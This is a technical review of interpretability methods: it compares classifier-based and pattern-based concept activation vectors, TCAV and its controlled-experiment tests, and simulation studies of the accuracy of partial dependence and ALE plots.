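A linear classifier can separate concept examples from reference examples very well and still give a poor concept direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating Neural Space* that this happens when noise affects several neurons together. They use "noise" to mean anything in the activations that is unrelated to the concept label, including other concepts.

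Take a layer with two neurons. The concept raises the first neuron's activation by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the correct direction is (1, 0). Each neuron has some noise of its own, with a variance of 0.1. A further source of noise, with a variance of 1, moves both neurons up or down together along the direction (0.71, 0.71). The second neuron contains no information about the concept, but it does show how much of the first neuron's activation is shared noise. A classifier can therefore do better by subtracting part of it. Applied to this case, the formula that Pahde and colleagues derive gives

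best weights = (1, −0.5/0.6) = (1, −0.83)

This direction is 40 degrees away from the concept, but with equal numbers of concept and reference examples, it raises the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 88%. Checking the CAV by its held-out accuracy would therefore favour the wrong direction. The second neuron plays the same role as the suppressor variable in the blood-test example.

Shared noise can push the TCAV score to 0 or 1 even when the network doesn't use the concept. Suppose the zebra logit is a2, so a step along the concept direction, (1, 0), leaves it unchanged. The classifier's CAV, scaled to length 1, is (0.77, −0.64), which gives every image a sensitivity of −0.64 and the class a score of 0. If the shared noise moved the neurons in opposite directions instead, the weights would be (1, 0.83) and the score would be 1, with the same network and concept. More examples wouldn't help,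 because they would only make the estimate of the wrong direction more precise.

Pahde and colleagues show the same effect with a two-dimensional model whose output does not depend on the concept. The correct sensitivity is therefore always zero, but the sensitivity computed from the classifier's CAV changes as they rotate the noise.

The scale of the activations causes a related problem. If one neuron's activations are multiplied by 10, the concept's effect on that neuron becomes ten times as large, but the neuron's weight in an unpenalised logistic regression becomes a tenth as large. If the concept and the classifier both point along (1, 1) before the rescaling, the concept then points along (10, 1) and the classifier along (0.1, 1), almost 79 degrees apart. Putting all neurons on a similar scale before fitting reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that analysts often skip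 this step.

### Pattern-based CAVs

As a remedy, Pahde and colleagues propose reversing the regression. They predict each neuron's activation from the concept label, rather than the label from the activations. With two groups of examples, the result is the difference between the groups' average activations, which they call a pattern-based CAV. In the two-neuron example, this CAV is (1, 0) on average, because noise unrelated to the label has the same average in both groups.

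They tested this with concepts whose true direction they could measure. They added timestamps to some photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated pictures of artificial birds with particular parts. The true direction for an image was the change in activations between its versions with and without the concept. The pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than those from a support vector machine on all three data sets and in all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16. As expected, the support vector machine separated the examples better.

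They also computed TCAV scores for the artificial birds. Each of the ten classes had one defining part, while the other parts varied at random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. With pattern-based CAVs, the scores were as far as possible from the neutral value of 0.5 in all three networks tested. With classifier-based CAVs, this happened in only one. However, this measure treats scores of 0 and 1 as equally good, although a defining part should raise the logit. Maps of where the sensitivity came from add useful evidence. In one network, they showed that noise in the classifier-based CAV outweighed the correct signal from the wing and made the total sensitivity negative.

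In a more practical test, Pahde and colleagues used CAVs to try to remove a shortcut by retraining VGG16 with a penalty on its sensitivity to the timestamp. Before retraining, the timestamp accounted for 62% of the network's reliance on image regions, as measured by a separate explanation method. Retraining with the pattern-based CAV reduced this share to 26%, while the classifier-based CAVs left it between 54% and 60%. Accuracy on pictures without timestamps fell from 82% to 80%.

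Pattern-based CAVs remove only the influence of noise unrelated to the concept label, so they do not solve the earlier problem of striped photographs that all show animals. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work. They also recommend classifier-based CAVs for deciding whether an image contains a concept, since separating examples is what a classifier does best.

### FastCAV and the assumption behind it

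Schmalwasser and colleagues developed FastCAV to save time, and it uses almost the same calculation. It takes the direction from the average of all the examples to the average of the concept examples. Schnoor and colleagues show that this gives a shorter vector in the same direction as the difference of averages, so the two are identical once scaled to length 1.

Across a range of image models, FastCAV computed CAVs 46 times as fast as a support vector machine on average. For one large model, the time per CAV fell from about 300 seconds to 6. FastCAV's CAVs were also much more stable. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained CAVs for the same concept with 30 different sets of random images and compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was between 0.60 and 0.83 for FastCAV and between 0.22 and 0.45 for the support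 vector machine.

*FastCAV* presents its method as a replacement for a standard linear classifier that leads to the same conclusions, and proves that the two methods give the same direction under certain assumptions. Both groups of activations must be normally distributed, and the noise must be equally large in every direction and uncorrelated between neurons. The link to support vector machines also requires nearly all the examples to influence the boundary, which is common in layers with many dimensions. If the noise is correlated, as in the two-neuron example, the equivalence fails. *FastCAV* recommends its vector because it resembles the classifier's direction, while *Navigating Neural Space* recommends the same vector because it differs from that direction.

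In the experiments, the cosine similarity between the two kinds of CAV was between 0.81 and 0.90, or angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. This is close for a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular. But the remaining difference can still change a TCAV score, because a slight turn of the CAV can change the sign of an image's sensitivity if the image's gradient is nearly perpendicular to the CAV. The ladybird scores led to similar conclusions with both methods, and FastCAV's scores usually varied less between runs. The difference of averages seems the better default for most purposes because it is faster, more stable and less affected by unrelated noise.

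### Concepts that no single direction can represent

All these methods assume that one direction represents the concept everywhere in the layer. Suppose vertical stripes raise a neuron's activation from 0 to 2, and horizontal stripes lower it to −2. If the concept examples contain equal numbers of both, their average is 0, the same as for photographs without stripes, so the difference of averages is zero. No single direction leads towards "striped" from every image.

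In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) replace the direction with a region. They fit a support vector machine with a curved boundary, which can enclose several separate clusters of concept examples. Their global score is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region. They report that regions capture the distribution of concept examples better than CAVs do, and that their explanations agree better with human annotations. The regions also stay the same under certain changes to the activation space that make no real difference, such as rotating it.

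However, the score no longer measures whether the network uses the concept. If the zebra logit did not depend on stripes but the layer still represented them, nearly every zebra would fall inside the "striped" region and the score would be close to 1. Such a score should be expected to agree with human annotations, because annotators also record which concepts are present. Regions also take more computation. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the time needed grows with the square of the number of reference examples, whereas for ordinary CAVs it grows in proportion to that number.

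Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the question of how the concept affects the prediction. They train a function c(a), which need not be linear, to predict the concept from an activation a. They then estimate how the logit h changes with the concept by comparing the two gradients. For one concept, the formula is

concept gradient = (∇h · ∇c) / (∇c · ∇c)

In the example with two kinds of stripes, suppose that c and the logit are both a1². Both gradients are 4 at a1 = 2 and −4 at a1 = −2. The concept gradient is 1 at both points, so more stripes of either kind raise the logit. A fixed CAV would give these two images sensitivities with opposite signs. If c is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, and the method gives the ordinary concept sensitivity up to a constant factor.

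With this flexibility, the analyst no longer has a single direction to inspect, compare with other concepts or use to steer the network. The analyst must also train a more complex model of the concept, which may need more examples, and two models that predict the concept equally well can have quite different gradients. A curved function also doesn't solve the problem of correlated noise. In the earlier two-neuron example, the best predictor of the concept would still subtract part of the second neuron's activation, and its gradient would point 40 degrees away from the concept.

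## Simulations that test partial dependence plots against a known truth

With real data, nobody knows the true relationship between the features and the outcome, so nobody can check a PDP against it. In a simulation, researchers choose a function to be the true relationship, generate rows of features, and compute each row's outcome as the function's value plus some noise. They then train a model on these rows and compare its PDP with the PDP of the function itself.

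This tests what a PDP reveals about the world, not whether it is faithful to the model.

### Four sources of error

Heiß and colleagues give the most detailed account of how such a curve goes wrong. Imagine repeating the whole experiment many times, with new data and a new model each time. At any value of the feature, the average squared gap between the estimated and true curves is

mean squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

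- Model bias is the gap that remains after averaging over all the trained models. For a PDP, it equals the models' average error over the whole population of the other features, including combinations that hardly ever occur.
- Estimation bias is a systematic error from the rows used to draw the curve. It is zero for a PDP drawn on held-out rows, because the average of a random sample is right on average. This proof fails for training rows, since the model depends on them.
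- Model variance arises because new training data produce a different model. It cannot exceed the average variance of the individual predictions.
- Estimation variance arises because a different sample of rows gives a different average, even for the same model.

The estimation variance at a given feature value is the variance of the ICE curves' heights there divided by the number of rows, n, as for any average of n independent numbers. Centring the curves, so that each averages zero, reduces this variance. In the earlier example, x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, a row's ICE curve has a height of 2 + x2²/2 + 2·x2 at x1 = 2. Centring removes x2²/2, which shifts the whole curve up or down, and leaves 2 + 2·x2. If x2 has a variance of 1, the estimation variance is 4/n, or 0.0032 with 1,250 rows. Without the interaction x1·x2, the centred height would be 2 for every row, so a single row would be enough to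 draw the right curve.

Heiß and colleagues confirmed both results by drawing PDPs of the true functions, rather than trained models, for samples of 10 to 1,000,000 rows. The error fell roughly as 1/n for a feature with interactions and was negligible at every sample size for a feature without them. ALE plots need more data because each of their K intervals is estimated only from the rows that fall within it, so the estimation variance is closer to K/n.

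### The experiments

Heiß and colleagues used three functions:

| Setting | True function | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2 | 4, normally distributed; x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9 |
| Friedman's test function | 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5 | 7, independent |
| Wave interference | √(x1² + x2² + 2·x1·x2·cos(θ1 − θ2)) | 6, independent |

Each setting includes two features that have no effect on the outcome. The outcome's standard deviation is five times that of the noise.

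The simulations used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up smooth curves for single features and smooth surfaces for pairs of features, and XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees. Each model had a version tuned for accuracy on new data and a version deliberately set to overfit, that is, to fit the noise in the training data. Every combination was run 30 times with 1,250 rows and 30 times with 10,000 rows, and the errors were averaged over about 100 values of the feature.

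### Training data or held-out data

Some practitioners worry that an overfitted model will behave unusually on its own training data, while others want to use as many rows as possible. Heiß and colleagues compared three options: using all the rows both to train the model and to draw the curve, training on 80% of the rows and drawing the curve on the other 20%, and five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation trains five models, each on four-fifths of the rows, draws each model's curve on the remaining fifth, and averages the five curves.

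For PDPs, the bias was about the same with all three, even for overfitted models, so the theoretical worry about training rows had no visible effect. The variance did differ. These are the figures for x1 in Friedman's function, with XGBoost and 1,250 rows:

| Curve and model | Training rows | Held-out rows | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP, tuned | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| PDP, overfitted | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
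| ALE, tuned | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| ALE, overfitted | 1.02 | 4.66 | 0.66 |

Held-out rows gave the worst estimates throughout, mainly because there were only 250 of them, which leaves two or three rows per interval in an ALE plot with about 100 intervals. Cross-validation roughly halved the variance of the overfitted model's PDP, because averaging five models cancels some of the noise each one fitted.

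Using the training rows therefore seems a sensible default. Cross-validation helps someone who wants to learn about the world and suspects overfitting. It is less suitable for an audit, because an auditor needs to know about the model in use, and the averaged curve doesn't exactly describe any of the five models.

### Why correlation hurt the PDP so much more than ALE

The choice of rows mattered far less than the choice of model and curve. In the correlated setting, with 1,250 rows and curves drawn on the training data, the mean squared errors for x1 were:

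| Model | PDP | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned XGBoost | 0.281 | 0.016 |
| Tuned GAM | 0.005 | 0.002 |

Heiß and colleagues compared each PDP with the true PDP and each ALE curve with the true ALE curve, so the PDP's larger error is not merely a result of the two methods measuring different things. The true curves also vary by similar amounts. The error of XGBoost's PDP is roughly 30% of the true curve's variance, while that of its ALE curve is between 1% and 2%.

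Nearly all of the PDP's error was bias. The variance between repetitions was 0.011, which leaves about 0.27 for the squared bias, so the curves were wrong in much the same way every time. The estimation variance was about 0.0001, so the PDP described the trained XGBoost model almost exactly, and the error came from what the model had learned.

Heiß and colleagues do not investigate what that was, but some algebra suggests an answer. The true function can be rewritten as

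x1 + x1²/2 + x2² − (x1 − x2)²/2

When x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, they are nearly equal in most rows, and the last term stays close to its average of 0.1. Its variance is 0.02, about a tenth of the noise variance. A model that replaces this term with the constant 0.1 has no interaction, yet fits the data almost as well as the true function.

The PDP of this simpler model is x1 + x1²/2, but the true PDP is x1. On a grid like the one in the experiment, the mean squared error is about 0.3. The model's ALE curve also has the shape x1 + x1²/2, but the true ALE curve is x1 + 0.45·x1², so the error is only about 0.003. Missing an interaction that is barely detectable in the data can therefore make the PDP badly wrong while the ALE curve stays nearly correct.

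Tuned XGBoost seems to have done something close to this. With 250 held-out rows, the PDP of the true function would have an estimation variance between 0.003 and 0.004, but for tuned XGBoost it was 0.0004. Since only interactions contribute to this variance, the model's interaction must have been much weaker than the real one over the range the PDP covers. The overfitted XGBoost had a higher estimation variance, 0.0020, and a smaller bias, 0.32 compared with 0.54 for the tuned model. However, the same calculation gives an error of about 0.3 for x2 as well, but the measured error on held-out rows was 0.17.

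If this is right, extrapolation explains most of the gap between 0.28 and 0.016. The simpler model differs substantially from the truth only where there are no data. At x1 = 2 and x2 = −2, for example, the true value is 0 and the simpler model predicts 7.9.

The GAM also had to predict for these unrealistic combinations, but its PDP error was 55 times smaller than XGBoost's. The GAM's form helped, because the true function is a sum of single-feature curves and a surface for one pair of features. XGBoost was also less accurate where there were data, but this explains much less of the difference, since XGBoost's ALE error was only about seven times the GAM's.

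Even a model with the right form could give an inaccurate PDP. With 10,000 rows, 8,000 for training and 2,000 held out for the plot, the overfitted GAM had a PDP error of 0.22 and an ALE error of 0.0017. Nearly all of the PDP's error was variance, presumably because the fitted surface rose or fell differently in the empty corners in each repetition.

XGBoost's PDP improved only slowly with more data. Going from 1,250 to 10,000 rows reduced its error on held-out rows from 0.30 to 0.18, while the ALE error fell from 0.047 to 0.005.

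With independent features, the PDP was more accurate than ALE. For x1 in Friedman's function, using tuned XGBoost with 1,250 rows, the held-out error was 0.042 for the PDP and 0.141 for ALE. In the wave setting, the errors were 0.040 and 0.104. This supports the extrapolation explanation, although these settings also use different functions from the correlated setting. A cleaner test would keep the correlated setting's function and reduce the correlation to zero.

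### How different models go wrong off the data

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) had already found a pattern that fits the bias of the trees and the variance of the overfitted GAM. The journal version is *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021). In their simplest experiment, the outcome is x1 plus a little noise, and x2 has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. They trained models on 200 rows and repeated this 100 times.

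Where there were data, random forests correctly learned that only x1 matters, but in the empty corners their predictions also depended on x2. A decision tree divides the space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each box. A box that covers the corner with high x1 and low x2 must therefore extend to an area that contains rows. If both features are high in those rows, the prediction is roughly right, but if both are low, it is far too low. The forest averages both kinds of tree, so its prediction is biased, and adding more trees would not remove the bias.

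The predictions of neural networks with 20 hidden units varied much more between repetitions in the empty corners than near the data. The average over many networks can therefore look reasonable even though any single network's PDP is unreliable, and an analyst usually has only one network.

Linear regression avoided both problems because a linear model is additive and correlation does not distort its PDP. This protection depends on the true relationship being linear, as it was in the simulations.

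Hooker and Mentch warn against repairing a partial dependence plot by averaging only the parts of the ICE curves that lie near real data. The resulting curve would show the effect of x2 as an effect of x1, as the conditional mean does.

Recent work does not entirely agree on how serious the problem is for trees. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) argues that the PDPs of tree ensembles stay close to the right scale even at a correlation of 0.85, because the values learned from the training data limit what the trees can predict elsewhere, but it did not test this by comparing predictions on and off the data. The argument is plausible, since this limit does prevent absurdly large predictions, but a curve can have the right scale and the wrong shape, as x1 + x1²/2 does in the correlated setting. The limit can even cause the error. At x1 = −2 and x2 = 2 the true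 value is −4, well below anything the function is likely to produce near the training data, so trees have little chance of predicting it.

Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, also treat distance from the data as the central problem. Their method estimates the local slope at each row from the model's predictions at all the corners of a small box around that row. In their simulations, it was more accurate than methods based on ALE, especially when features were highly correlated. But a box has 2^p corners for p features, so 20 features would require more than a million predictions per row.

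Such comparisons depend on what counts as the truth. Heiß and colleagues note that Chang and Chang compared PDPs, ALE plots and their own method with a single truth based on derivatives. If that truth is the ALE curve, even a perfect PDP will appear wrong. In the correlated setting, the PDP of the exact function would have an error of about 0.24 against the true ALE curve, even with no error from the model or the sample.

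Accuracy can also differ between features of the same model. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) trained neural networks on 50 samples from a known function and measured the error of several partial dependence functions. The error was about 0.8 for one pair of features and two to five times as large for the others. The paper attributes the smaller error to the first pair's simple effect, which was easy to learn. Good overall accuracy therefore does not guarantee that every curve is equally accurate.

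### Confidence bands from refitted models

Outside a simulation, an analyst has one data set and cannot measure any of these errors directly, but can estimate how much the curve would change with different data. In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) propose training the model about 15 times on random subsets of the rows, drawing each model's PDP using the rows left out, and averaging the curves. The spread of the curves gives a confidence band around the average.

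The difficulty is that the subsets overlap, so the models resemble one another more than models trained on separate data would. The usual formula divides the variance of the curves by the number of models, m, which makes the band too narrow. Molnar and colleagues use a correction from earlier work on estimating prediction error:

variance of the average curve = (1/m + n_test/n_train) × variance between the curves

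With 15 models, each trained on 63.2% of the rows, the factor in brackets rises from 0.07 to 0.65, which makes the band about three times as wide.

They tested this on a linear and a non-linear function, with 100 or 1,000 rows, using linear models, decision trees and random forests. Over 10,000 repetitions they counted how often a 95% band contained the target curve:

| How the training sets arise | Without correction | With correction |
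|---|---|---|
| New data for every model | 95% | not needed |
| Drawing rows with replacement | 38–59% | 86–98% |
| Drawing rows without replacement | 33–51% | 80–95% |

The correction is clearly worth using, although the bands often remain somewhat too narrow. Training more models does not solve this. Beyond about 20 models, the bands hardly narrowed further, and coverage got worse as the number of models increased, because the extra models added no new data.

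Some models, such as Gaussian processes, provide their own estimates of uncertainty. Molnar and colleagues found that bands based on these estimates had much lower coverage than bands from refitting, 34–35% compared with 95% even for a linear model of the correct form. The model's own estimates leave out the estimation variance. But those curves were not centred, and a linear model has no interactions, so the missing variance affects only the height of the curve. The model's own band may be adequate for a reader who cares only about the curve's shape.

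A more important limitation of all these coverage figures is that their target is the average PDP the training procedure would produce over many data sets, not the PDP of the true function. The two are the same if the procedure is unbiased, an assumption that Molnar and colleagues describe as critical and hard to test. Many procedures introduce bias on purpose to reduce variance and improve predictions.

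In the correlated setting, tuned XGBoost's PDPs for x1 had a standard deviation of about 0.11 between repetitions, so a 95% band would extend roughly 0.2 in each direction. The typical bias was about 0.5, so the band would miss the true curve over much of its length. A narrow band does show that the curve is repeatable, which is still useful for dismissing small bumps. Molnar and colleagues studied heart disease in 918 people, using a version of the PDP that accounts for correlations. One random forest's curve had a bump at around age 50, which became smoother when they averaged 15 refits.

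### The limits of a chosen truth

Simulations give exact errors, but only for the cases that researchers choose to simulate. Heiß and colleagues used functions with four to seven features, and only one of their three settings has correlated features, a single pair. Real data sets can have hundreds of features with complicated dependence among them. Heiß and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few features and two types of model. With 30 repetitions, some results are also noisy. For a few ALE curves, the estimated total variance was smaller than the estimate of one of its components, the estimation variance.

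The choice of function can favour one model over another. The GAM did well in the correlated setting partly because the true function had exactly the form a GAM assumes. The trees might have done better if the function had included sharp thresholds or interactions among three features.

It is also unclear whether real data have a true PDP when features are strongly dependent. A simulation's formula gives a value for every combination of features, including those that never occur, but Molnar and colleagues point out that the expected outcome is undefined for a combination that cannot exist in reality. An error of 0.28 would then have no equivalent in real data, because there would be no correct curve to measure it against.

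An analyst can make a simulation more relevant by keeping the real rows of features, generating outcomes from an invented function, and running the same training procedure on this data. This tests the procedure with the real correlations and number of features, but the invented function may still be simpler than the true one.

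## Controlled experiments on TCAV

Simulations that test partial dependence plots start from a formula, but nobody can write a formula for how a network should recognise zebras, so researchers who test TCAV control the training data instead. They add a cue that the network will learn, leave out a cue so that the network cannot learn it, or train the network to detect a single concept. They then check whether the TCAV scores match what the network must have learned.

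A TCAV score can be wrong in such a test because the CAV does not point towards the concept, or because the score badly summarises the network's response to a sound CAV. Some experiments compute no TCAV score and examine only the CAVs, or only how well a linear classifier (a linear probe) can detect a concept from a layer's activations.

### Captions written into the images

Kim and colleagues built a data set of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. They trained four networks, each on a version with a different share of wrong captions. Without noise, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At a noise level of 30%, each caption had a 30% chance of being swapped for a random word, such as "rabbit". A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

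To find out whether each network relied on images or captions, Kim and colleagues measured its accuracy on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. They then computed TCAV scores for an image concept, defined by pictures of the class, and a caption concept, defined by captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

At every noise level, the networks recognised cabs well without captions, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the score for the image concept rose with the noise level. TCAV therefore identified the more important cue for cabs and tracked the change for cucumbers. People who looked at saliency maps of the same networks did little better than chance.

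This is good evidence that TCAV scores can track what a network uses, but the test is coarse. Accuracy without captions does not determine what the TCAV score should be, so the test can check only which of two cues matters more and whether a trend goes in the right direction. The test also measures the effect of removing the captions completely, while TCAV measures the effect of a tiny step. For example, a network could recognise every cab without a caption and still raise the cab logit when the word "cab" appears.

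The image concept was also an easy case. Its examples were pictures of the class, so a step towards it should raise the class logit in almost any network that recognises the class by its appearance. "Striped" is a harder case because it is only one of many cues for a zebra.

In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) later tried to measure how much a concept contributes, which the TCAV score does not measure. Their method uses integrated gradients to divide the logit among the layer's activations. It then adds up the parts that belong to the concept, counting only the regions of the picture where the concept appears, and averages the totals over many pictures. In their own controlled experiment, its results matched the ground truth better than TCAV's.

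### Networks trained to detect one concept

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, tested TCAV on a harder task with real clinical concepts. For each of four features of skin lesions, such as pigmentation, they paired pictures with high and low values of that feature but similar values of six others. They then trained three convolutional networks and one vision transformer to tell the high-value pictures from the low-value ones. (A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and compares them with one another.) All 16 networks learned to do this accurately, so each network's highest TCAV score should be for the feature it was trained to detect.

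TCAV passed if this happened in at least six of eight settings and the score differed significantly from the scores of random CAVs. It passed for 11 of the 12 convolutional networks and for none of the four transformers.

Two other methods passed for all 16. One was a counterfactual audit, which uses an image generator to strengthen one feature in an artificial picture and records the change in the logit. The other was a regression that predicts the logit from measurements of the features in real pictures. Rahman and colleagues also compared each method's ranking of the features across networks, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

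| Method | Networks whose target it found | Agreement between training runs of one architecture | Agreement between different classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regression on features | 16 of 16 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| TCAV, their own code | 11 of 16 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| TCAV, Captum's default settings | 0 of 3 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The test favours the regression because the matched pairs removed most of the correlation between features, and the regression's main weakness is that it confuses correlated features. The labels also came from another model's estimates rather than from experts. Neither point explains TCAV's poor results, since its examples came from the same estimates. TCAV's low agreement between classifiers would be acceptable if the classifiers used different features, but the other two methods showed the classifiers to be much more similar.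 With Captum's default settings, almost 96% of the TCAV scores were exactly 0 or 1, which leaves little basis for ranking the features.

Rahman and colleagues also trained a network on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, so it had nothing real to learn, and its logits hardly varied between pictures. Its largest TCAV effect was still 83% as large as the typical value for the real melanoma classifiers, far above the researchers' preset limit of 25%. This happened because TCAV uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a negligible response counts as much as a large one. The corresponding figure for the counterfactual audit was 2%, mostly because the audit measures effects in units of the logit, which lets readers see that the effects are tiny. When Rahman and colleagues divided each network's effects by the spread of its logits, the figure rose to 47%.

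### Scores that differ between layers

Nicolson and colleagues tested CAVs on Elements, a collection of artificial images they designed for the purpose. Each image contains several small shapes, which vary in colour, brightness, size, texture and position. An image belongs to the class "striped triangles", for example, if at least one shape in it is both striped and a triangle. A network can classify such images accurately only if it uses the right concepts, so we know which concepts an accurate network uses.

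They first asked whether CAVs for the same concept in two layers can be equivalent. Let *f* be the part of the network between the layers, *a* the activation in the earlier layer, and v1 and v2 the two CAVs. They call the CAVs consistent if, for every input,

f(a + v1) = f(a) + v2

In other words, adding v1 in the earlier layer must have exactly the same effect as adding v2 in the later one. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, if f is smooth, this is possible only if

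f(a) = g(a) + M·a + b

where M is a matrix, b is a constant and g repeats itself exactly every time a moves by v1. A step of v1 then leaves g unchanged and adds M·v1, whatever the image. If f were simply a², a step of 1 would add 3 when a is 1 and 5 when a is 2, so no single v2 could match it. Real networks are not linear between most layers, and one would hardly ever repeat itself at intervals of exactly one CAV.

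In a network trained on ImageNet, CAVs for "striped" in different layers were not equivalent, though they were closer to equivalent than random CAVs were. Some mismatch remained even when Nicolson and colleagues adjusted v2 to minimize it.

The theorem does not mean that TCAV scores must disagree between layers. For two layers to give the same score, the two small steps need only push the logit in the same direction for the same share of images, and the sizes of the steps' effects can differ. Nicolson and colleagues therefore measured the agreement of the scores separately. If p is the share of layers in which a concept's score is above the mean for random CAVs, their measure is

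consistency = |2 × (p − 0.5)|

Consistency is 1 if all the layers are on the same side of the random mean and 0 if they are evenly split. Counting only statistically significant scores, it averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for six ImageNet classes and 16 concepts. This means that, on average, about 92% of the layers for Elements and 93% for ImageNet were on the majority side. But consistency was 0.5 or less for 23% of the class-concept pairs in Elements and 14% in ImageNet. With four layers, a value of 0.5 means that one is on the opposite side from the other three.

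Some of the disagreements between layers would change an analyst's conclusion. For the class "solid red squares", one layer's score suggested that a cross makes the class more likely, while the next layer's suggested the opposite. The negative score is more plausible because a cross is not a square. Linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed a problem. In the ImageNet network, "striped" had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" only in a late layer.

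Computing CAVs in several layers, as Nicolson and colleagues recommend, can reveal disagreement between layers but may not resolve it. In their melanoma network, a ruler in the photograph appeared to make a melanoma diagnosis more likely according to one layer's score and less likely according to another's. The accuracies of the two layers' CAVs differed by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to prefer either. The disagreement is mainly a reason not to present one layer's score as a fact about the whole network. Each score can still correctly describe the response to its own CAV.

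### Concepts that are mixed together

A CAV for one concept can also represent another concept that is correlated with it in the training data. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, every triangle was red and no other shape was. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first network and a slight positive association in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

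CAVs for mutually exclusive colours tended to point in opposing directions, so moving towards "red" also meant moving away from "blue" and "green". A high score for red could therefore partly reflect the absence of other colours.

Even the slight association in the second network affected the TCAV scores. For "striped triangles", the first network had high scores in several layers only for "striped" and "triangle", which is correct. The second also had a high score for "red", although colour is not part of the definition. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it was unlikely to be using colour.

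This argument is not conclusive. Perfect accuracy shows that the network can recognise a striped triangle without red, but red could still raise the logit. Red shapes in the training data were always triangles, so the network could have learned to use red as extra evidence. If it did, the high score was faithful. This could be tested by recolouring the shapes in an image, keeping everything else the same, and measuring the change in the logit.

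They recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts and checking whether the similarities make sense. This can show that two concepts are mixed together, but not which of them the network uses. If the two concepts always occur together, as in the third version of Elements, they cannot be separated using the available images.

Location can become part of a CAV in the same way. If all the examples of stripes have them on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs on stripes in one part of the picture, then arranged each CAV's entries by image position. The large entries were in roughly the same place as the stripes.

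They also used this to test TCAV by training a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left" and computing separate CAVs for stripes and triangles on each side. The scores for the left-hand concepts were high, while those for the right-hand concepts often did not differ significantly from random. This is a more specific success for TCAV than the caption experiment, because the scores distinguished the same texture in two places. It also suggests that an analyst who does not care about location should choose examples that show the concept in many places.

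### The choice of example images

Two analysts can collect very different pictures under the same concept name. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters for a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They trained CAVs for 32 concepts, including "ceiling", "box" and "rock", once with pictures from the ADE20k dataset and once with pictures from the Pascal dataset.

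The linear classifiers recognised the concepts reasonably well in both collections. But the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was below 0.1, so they were about 85 degrees apart. For "rock" it was slightly negative. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections caused this. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of the ADE20k ones.

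Part of the difference may be random variation, since support vector machines can give quite different CAVs from the same concept examples. Training two CAVs on separate halves of ADE20k would show how much similarity to expect between CAVs from the same collection.

This result is also about CAVs, not TCAV scores. Suppose the gradient of a logit is (1, 1) for every image. The CAVs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a sensitivity of 1 and a TCAV score of 1. If the gradient were (1, −1) instead, the first CAV would have a TCAV score of 1 and the second a score of 0. When CAVs differ this much, it is unsafe to assume that their scores agree, and the only way to find out is to compute them.

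Ramaswamy and colleagues did find that two other methods gave different explanations when the example images came from ADE20k rather than Pascal. The first method predicts the network's output from the objects that people have labelled in each picture. It explained "hockey arena" by objects such as a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with ADE20k, but by "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. The second method names individual neurons after concepts, and it gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the collection. These results support a general warning about the choice of example images, but they do not measure how often a TCAV score would change.

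The same paper questions whether the concepts used in explanations are simple enough for that purpose. If a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets, toilets should be easier to learn than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well a linear classifier could learn each concept from a network's activations, adjusting the score for how common the concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in a widely used collection, compared with 37.5% for the scenes they are used to explain. For a collection of bird photographs, the figures were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. In one method's explanation of "bathroom", all five of the most important concepts, including "toilet" and "shower", were harder to learn than "bathroom".

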